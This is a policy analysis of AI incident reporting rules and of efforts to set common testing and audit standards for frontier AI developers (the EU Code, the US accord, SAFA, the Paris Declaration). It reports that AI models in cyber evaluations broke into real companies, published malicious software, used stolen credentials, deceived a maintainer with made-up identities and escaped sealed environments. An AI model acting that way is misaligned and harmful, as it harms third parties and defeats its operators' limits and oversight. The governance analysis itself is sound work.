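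The federal requirement to report AI incidents came from the White House's Super Intelligence Force. In its statement, the force called disclosure and repair a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). A week later, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that defined incidents much more clearly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that compromise the limits their operator has set, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

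Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a computer system is the target, while in a control incident, the AI is the source. If an attacker tricks a model with hidden instructions, that is not primarily a control incident. The guidance also covers near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

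Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and did not create a reporting duty of this kind for AI developers.

### One break-in under each rule

The PyPI incident, which Anthropic identified on 24 July, is a useful test of incident reporting. A model had published malicious software that real systems installed, and had used stolen credentials to enter a company unrelated to the exercise.

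California's law would probably not have required a report. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below the law's definition of catastrophic, and Anthropic found no sign that the model had tried to hide its actions. Even the invented identities in AISI's test would probably fall outside the fourth category, because the model used them to deceive a software maintainer rather than its developer. New York's 72-hour deadline, which would have fallen on 27 July, would probably not have applied either, because its law uses a similar definition.

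The EU's Code would probably cover the incident as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. A five-day deadline counted from 24 July would have fallen on 29 July, the day before Anthropic published its account. However, the Act itself requires an outcome such as serious harm to property, and lawyers could dispute whether one company's stolen credentials qualify.

If the federal requirement had existed in July, Anthropic would have had to tell officials about the incident immediately. The incident would also fit the definition of a control incident fairly well, because the definition includes implicit limits as well as explicit ones. The instructions did not specify which systems were in scope, but they did state that there was no internet access.

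When an AI model broke into a real company, the only rule then in force that plausibly required a report was European. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes California's SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says the state will need to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. A definition of reportable incidents that starts at death or injury will produce very little of that evidence until people have been seriously harmed.

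The reporting duties also fall on developers. Neither American state law would have required AISI, which published one of the fullest accounts, to report anything, because it is a tester and a British government body.

As with disease outbreaks, a short reporting deadline does not speed up detection, because the clock usually starts when the developer learns of the incident. In the Philadelphia case, a 72-hour limit would have started in late September, about two months after the police received the false tip. Rules on monitoring would probably lead to earlier reports in more cases than shortening the deadline again.

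### The OECD's common definitions

The OECD has tried to give these reporting systems common definitions. Its *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights, other legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a "hazard".

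*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 fields for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. The fields include the date, the type and severity of the harm, who suffered it, and what the AI system was doing. Countries that use the same fields can combine their records even if their laws set different reporting deadlines.

The OECD uses these definitions in its monitor, which gathers incidents from news reports. The European Commission has aimed to align its guidance on serious incidents with the OECD's work, and the AI Act lists much the same harms. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, also defines an incident by harm to people, infrastructure, rights or property.

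The American definition of a control incident starts instead with the breach of a limit. None of the 20 visa applications was processed, and the State Department's systems were not compromised, so the case is at most a hazard in the OECD's terms, though it looks like a full incident under the federal guidance. Both classifications are reasonable, but a database that mixed them would be as hard to interpret as the combined lists of "exploited" software flaws.

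A shared reporting form is also of little use in a country that has no system for receiving reports. Qiao and colleagues assessed public arrangements in 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

### Channels between governments

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Donald Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

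The value of such a channel depends on what each government knows and chooses to share. The US government learned of the visa applications from Anthropic, five months after the first one. If a Chinese ministry had asked in May about a similar event, US officials could only have said, truthfully, that they knew of none. The two governments would also need to agree on whether to report breaches that cause no harm. If one reports every control incident and the other reports only those that cause damage, the first will soon suspect the second of hiding incidents.

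The channel could still help with the narrower problem of one government mistaking a testing accident for a deliberate attack. Suppose an AI agent in an American test breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators would see an attack from American machines and might conclude that the US government ordered it. A quick message explaining that it came from a test, with the times and network addresses involved, would give them details to check. Both governments would benefit from avoiding the mistake, so this is closer to a coordination problem than to free-riding. However, a government could also send the same message to disguise a deliberate attack.

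Other governments are at an earlier stage. On 9 November, nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). They recognised the value of aligning how they classify incidents and of sharing timely information among companies, among governments, and between the two. As for a new mechanism, they committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta.

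### Do reports change what others do?

The best evidence that one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own systems comes from the week after 21 July. Anthropic states that it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Within a day it found three break-ins, one of them six months old and previously unnoticed. It then stopped its cybersecurity tests and told the organisations concerned. Anthropic later built a test modelled partly on the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's disclosure also changed what the company looks for in new models.

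The same disclosure did not prevent an incident at AISI, whose agents began attacking real people on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic had halted its own tests on 23 July but did not make this public until 30 July. AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. OpenAI had described models escaping from a sealed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately left its own open, so the lesson may not have seemed to apply. An earlier warning about the Irregular cases, in which models used an open connection, would have been more relevant.

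After its own incident, AISI announced tighter network controls and live monitoring, and it no longer allows open access as standard practice in cyber tests. Anthropic has set security requirements for outside partners that test its unreleased models without safeguards. It is less clear whether Meta and Google found their cases because others had published theirs. Anthropic had urged other laboratories to carry out similar reviews, and the timing is consistent with this, but Meta and Google may already have been looking.

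Government action also followed reports. The Super Intelligence Force announced its requirement a day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms. The three agencies published their guidance a week later, but they had probably been preparing it for longer. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people on the subject in May. The disclosure may have affected the politics of mandatory reporting more than the content of the guidance.

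Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the incidents, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the company withheld a new model from AISI. A pause makes sense while a tester repairs its defences. But if an institute that reports its own accident loses access to the next model, other testers may be slower to report theirs.

All these examples rest on public announcements. California's law does much less to inform other developers. The Office of Emergency Services may share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but everyone else must wait for an annual summary, starting in 2027, that gives combined figures and names nobody. A company with the same misconfigured test environment might therefore learn of the fault a year late. The software industry gives each flaw a public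 identifier so that everyone who runs the affected product can find it, but the misconfiguration that affected Anthropic had none.

### Confidential reports and public ones

Companies have good reasons to want confidentiality. Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to see. Details of a break-in can also expose the victim. Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI attack but said it could not yet publish the others without endangering the organisations affected.

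Early publication can also spread a wrong explanation. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after further analysis led it to conclude that Mythos 5 had disregarded clear evidence that its targets were real. It also concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model said. A developer that acted on the July explanation would have fixed its network settings without changing how it trained its models.

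That is a better reason to separate facts from causes in a first report than to keep the report secret. The July post was right about the dates, the open connection and the number of systems affected, which were the facts other companies needed to check their own tests. The EU's Code already uses staged reporting, with a first report within days, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, but these reports go to regulators.

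Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anthropic's revision came from its own staff, but the company has given METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information, for an independent investigation. Some of what METR reads will never be suitable for publication. AISI and Anthropic have a similar arrangement, in which a few people see complete records and more people see edited ones.

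The case for secrecy is strongest for transcripts, victims' names and working attack methods, and weakest for the fact that an incident occurred and the fault that allowed it. A rule could require developers to tell the affected organisations and a government body at once, then publish the basic facts within a week or two. Legislators could also bar courts from using the report itself as evidence of liability, so engineers would have less to fear from writing an honest account. The underlying logs would remain open to investigators, and a company couldn't shield them by including them in a report. Customers might still leave a developer that reports its failures for one that has not looked for any.

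## Common rules for testing and auditing frontier AI

No common rule requires frontier AI developers to test for the same dangers. Each developer decides in its own safety framework which abilities to test for, which results count as dangerous and how to respond. Since mid-2025, governments and companies have made at least four attempts to agree on a shared approach.

### One danger in three frameworks

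The frameworks' treatment of cyberattacks shows how much they differ. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it can automate either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

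Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional severe harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that could sabotage the work people trust them with, and one for automated research. It has none for cyberattacks, though Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and filters requests for help with attacks.

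| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the cyber threshold | High, then Critical | Critical capability level | None |
| What the model can do | Automate attacks; at Critical, defeat well-defended systems alone | Help people cause additional severe harm | – |
| What the developer must do | High: add safeguards before release. Critical: add them during development too | Make a case for safety before general release | Nothing specific to cyberattacks |

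OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "critical" differently in their frameworks. OpenAI uses it for the higher of its two levels, while Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is probably closer to OpenAI's lower level, High. A minister who hears that both companies' models have reached a "critical" cyber level could easily think the models are equally dangerous.

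Another difference is that Google DeepMind assesses how much a model helps people, while OpenAI mainly assesses what it can automate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A model that tripled a criminal gang's output but still needed the gang at every step might cross Google DeepMind's threshold and not OpenAI's. The commentary also describes OpenAI's High threshold as vague and its Critical threshold as extremely high.

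By August 2026, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in a new model. It had rated its earlier models High. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the new model was Astra, and OpenAI changed several safety practices and began rewriting its safety framework.

Requiring safeguards whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is stricter than requiring them only when a crossing has been shown. Suppose two developers both set a threshold at 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and each has a model that solves 44. The 95 per cent range around that score runs from about 34 to 54. Because the range includes 50, a developer that acts unless it can rule out a crossing would have to add safeguards, while one that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would add none. A common threshold would therefore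 need a common test and a common way of dealing with uncertainty.

### Why developers want their rivals bound too

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to on its own.

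Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Such commitments are useful in a coordination problem, as long as someone can give developers grounds for that confidence.

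Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence, so that developers do not seek out the most lenient country. Anthropic benefits from rules that bind its competitors, but its reasoning closely follows the free-rider model.

Anyone writing a common rule must account for developers' frameworks that keep changing. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the preceding two and a half years. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the 26 May version revised a threshold for novel weapons. An auditor who confirms in June that a developer follows its policy therefore needs to state which version the audit covered.

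### Four attempts at common rules

| | EU Code of Practice | US accord | SAFA (planned) | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Risk assessment, security, outside evaluation, incident reports | Safety teams, outside auditors, control standards, board reviews | Standards for pre-release tests, incident reports and auditors | A common evaluation framework, published findings, shared warnings |
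| Members | Most leading Western developers, but not Meta | Six US companies | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; others undecided | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Who checks | The EU's AI Office | Auditors hired by the companies | Undecided | National authorities and outside evaluators |
| Sanction | Fines for breaking the AI Act | None announced | Not set out | None |

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of the four. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable general-purpose models and requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

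Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign. The Code gives signatories a recognised way to show that they comply, while companies that decline, as Meta did, must show it by other means. The AI Office can use its powers against both.

Under the Code, a developer must divide each risk into tiers, decide which tiers are acceptable, test the model and send the AI Office a report before release. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. But developers define the tiers themselves. The Code gives them the same names for the four dangers but doesn't specify how capable a model must be to count as dangerous.

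These rules have changed what companies publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. Its table of contents lists risk tiers under the Code's four headings, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's older framework, which remains the basis for its internal decisions, concentrates on biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities. A regulator can now compare OpenAI's entry on cyber offence with another signatory's. It is harder to tell whether the Code made OpenAI's models safer, since OpenAI may have described existing practices in new words.

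Companies have also influenced governments. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules and for the laws in California and New York. This helped both legislators and companies, because the laws were built largely around methods that companies had already tried themselves.

### The American accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. The vice president presented the accord as proof that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

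The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published the deadlines below, as reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
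| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is complying |

The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to apply. Each company also sets its own standards, so one could require its staff to be able to shut down a misbehaving model within ten minutes, another could allow 24 hours, and both could pass their audits. The timetable sets no deadline for auditors to finish, and the White House has not said how it will monitor the companies, as ABC News reported in November.

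Still, the deadlines are an improvement on the September text. Outsiders will be able to see in January whether each company has named an auditor and published a plan, and with only six companies, any that has not will stand out. That is enough pressure for easy steps such as hiring an auditor, but probably too little for harder ones such as delaying a model after a bad audit.

### SAFA and the financial regulator it copies

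Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an American standards body for frontier AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed it on 14 July 2026, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees the country's stockbrokers, as a model. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first but later required to sell in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

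FINRA is a private body, but with few exceptions, American law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. The industry pays for FINRA, but public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on its board.

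Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an order to create one but stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, and then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. This account comes from 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a summary of reporting by the news site The Information. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

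| | FINRA | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided; no law requires it |
| Funding | Industry | Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Fines and expulsion | Yes | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Public majority on the board | Yes | Undecided |

SAFA would therefore be a private body like FINRA, but so far the plan lacks the features that give FINRA its power. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has explained how SAFA would enforce its standards. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting accidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. Certifying auditors could be valuable even without fines, because the accord leaves each company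 to decide who is fit to audit it.

Expulsion from FINRA usually ends a broker's business, but an AI developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling. Expulsion would hurt the developer only if customers, insurers or a law required membership. Suppose following a SAFA rule would delay a model by a month, costing the developer $200 million, and SAFA would discover half of all violations. The threat of expulsion would then deter a company that considers only money only if being outside SAFA would cost it more than $400 million. Membership in a new body with three members is unlikely to be worth that much to any of them.

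SAFA could inspect its members as thoroughly as INPO inspects nuclear plants, but it would have no regulator to back it up if a member refused to act.

### Who signed in Paris

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the only one of the four that governments and companies from several continents signed together. According to the text published by Government.nl, the signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and create a shared public repository. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, and governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

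The publication promise would fill a gap. If ten institutes reported the model version, settings and results in the same format, a government with no testers of its own could compare their findings. But the declaration sets no deadline for publication and leaves open who decides which findings are sensitive. Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate", wording much like that in their own frameworks.

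Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed the declaration. The United States, China, Germany and India did not. The signatories want the NAAIMES network to help make results comparable, but of its nine countries, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed.

The companies that signed were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX did not sign, although all four had signed the American accord six weeks earlier. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Some companies may have objected to the text and others may not have been at the meeting, so a missing signature is weak evidence of a company's views. But because each document lacks signatures from some leading developers, neither can serve as a common rule for all of them,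 even in the West.

The accord attracted Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had helped to stop a federal regulator. Both probably joined because it left the standards to the companies. Other governments would learn more about a company from its signing a stricter accord, but fewer companies might sign one.

### Audit laws

Legislation can bind companies that would never sign a voluntary agreement. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company covered by the law could leave the federal accord in 2027 and still need an auditor in 2028.

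Illinois and New York both built on California's SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) describes the California approach as one in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims. An audit that checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework can detect broken commitments but not a weak framework, and it could even reward a developer for committing to little.

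Suppose developer A promises to test every model for 30 days but tests for only 25, while developer B promises five days and tests for five. An audit against their own promises would fail A and pass B, although A tested five times as long. A law can reduce this problem by setting a minimum testing period, or by requiring auditors to publish what each developer did along with the verdict, so readers can compare them.

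Congress has not passed a national equivalent. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, has sections on the federal testing centre, transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. A single federal audit would spare companies from repeating the work for each state, but it would also make the whole country depend on one definition of an adequate audit.

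### Whether the federal tester is independent

The American government already tests models through CAISSI. According to an AP report in Newsday, an executive order of June 2026 set up a process, voluntary for developers, for vetting the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release. CAISSI plays a part in that process.

The rules of the process are secret. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked the president to publish them. Secrecy about attack methods is easy to defend, but when the rules are also secret, a developer cannot tell whether officials treat its rivals the same way, and a foreign government has little reason to rely on the results.

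Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the Commerce Secretary had invited six months earlier to co-manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to decisions about AI.

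That reason deserves some weight, because evaluators often find that nobody acts on their results, and a tester who works beside the decision-makers is more likely to be heard. ABC News reports that some people also expect the change to bring CAISSI more prominence and money. The centre also needs stability, since one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months.

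Critics worry that officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. They are concerned about incentives more than they are accusing anyone of having changed a result. The White House has publicly committed to cooperating with the companies, and a finding that one of their models is too dangerous to release would embarrass both sides. Outsiders could detect such pressure more easily if they could compare CAISSI's reports with other institutes' tests of the same model. However, CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, and Congress began asking why in August.

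CAISSI could stay close to decision-makers and still protect its findings by keeping evidence separate from decisions, as governments do under Mutual Acceptance of Data. It could brief the White House first, then publish its methods and main results on a fixed date, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Do shared rules protect the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him accepting that AI needs guardrails but disputing who gets to write them. Cohere signed in Paris two months later, which is consistent with that position.

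Rules can favour large companies through cost alone. If a full set of outside tests costs $10 million, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with $50 million spends 20 per cent. The larger company might welcome a rule that hurts it slightly if it hurts a smaller competitor much more.

Anthropic says that third parties should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary work, and California applies its stricter duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company might train or modify a model that is just as dangerous as a large company's. A threshold based on what a model can do avoids this gap, but it requires some testing to find out who needs further testing. A short, cheap screening test paid for from a common fund would limit that burden.

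SAFA plans to set the criteria for which models need evaluation. According to 李, the working group does not expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download, but they could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. Their competitors would by then have written those standards, and some people in the industry fear that this could keep makers of open models out of the market. Giving independent experts and smaller developers a majority of the votes would address this better than promising to consult them.

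Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding for a body that tests frontier models, because the work requires expensive computers and rare specialists. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the danger of industry funding to that of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated. It recommends that neutral funders pay for writing the standards, AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, and a separate operation carry out the evaluations. Companies could still influence the standards through their expertise, which few others have.

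### Competition law

Some safety rules resemble the agreements between rivals that competition law is meant to stop. For example, if three developers agree to test every model for 30 days before releasing it, customers wait longer for all three developers' models. Felstead identifies the main concerns as restrictions on output, price fixing, dividing up markets and exchanging sensitive business information. The legal risk depends on the type of cooperation.

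| Cooperation | Likely legal difficulty |
|---|---|
| Publishing a common test method | Small, if any company can use it |
| Sharing incident reports | Moderate, if the reports reveal product plans |
| Testing each other's unreleased models | Greater, because rivals see what is coming |
| Agreeing to pause or delay releases | Greatest, because it directly limits output |

The ranking is a rough judgement, not a legal test. American courts would often weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn plain agreements to fix prices or divide markets whatever the benefits. In 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies have less official guidance.

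Felstead argues that fear of a lawsuit can deter companies from useful cooperation even if they would win, and suggests new laws or official guidance to create safe harbours, conditions under which companies know they are protected. A 2004 law already provides a partial safe harbour for standards bodies. A body that notifies the authorities faces ordinary rather than triple damages in an antitrust case. The law covers only bodies that are open, balanced and run by consensus, and it does not protect the companies that take part.

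Government supervision would give SAFA a stronger defense against antitrust claims. In 1975 the US Supreme Court rejected an antitrust claim over the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because Congress had put them under the SEC's control. FINRA has some similar protection. SAFA's founders gain speed by going ahead without a government supervisor, but they lose the best legal argument for the strict rules that would make SAFA effective.

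### Can rules come before the methods are ready?

Testing methods are immature. The Council on Foreign Relations points to benchmarks on which models soon reach the maximum score, results reported without a margin of error, and certificates for systems that change soon afterwards. A law that required a particular hacking test in 2026 might still require it in 2030, even if every model could pass it by then or developers had trained their models on it. Official methods can last a long time, as the slow replacement of animal tests in chemical regulation shows.

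Waiting also has a drawback, because governments learn little from companies that have no duty to test or disclose anything. Ziosi and colleagues call this an evidence dilemma, since governments may entrench a bad policy if they act early but leave people exposed if they act late. They see SB 53 as a way out because it creates evidence for later rules.

A rule can also specify what evaluators must disclose without prescribing the test. OpenAI wants evaluators to state which system they tested, what tools it could use, how they tried to draw out its abilities, what resources they had and how they checked the results. These questions will still apply when today's benchmarks are obsolete. OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into separate modules of practical criteria that third parties can check. Evaluators could then replace the module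 on hacking without renegotiating the one on record-keeping.

UK AISI's October 2026 plan, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, takes a similar approach. An institute can revise best-practice advice in weeks, whereas an ISO standard is typically revised only after five years. But companies can ignore advice, so it will do little to reduce free-riding until a law, an insurer or a large customer refers to it.

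Regulators could write a duty to test into law and put the test method in guidance. The law would require developers to test their models for cyberattack ability with a current, published method, let an independent evaluator repeat the test, and explain any departure from the guidance. The guidance would name the method and its expiry date. If nobody renewed the method by then, developers would have to justify their own choice of test to the regulator. An obsolete benchmark therefore could not stay in force just because experts had not agreed on a replacement.
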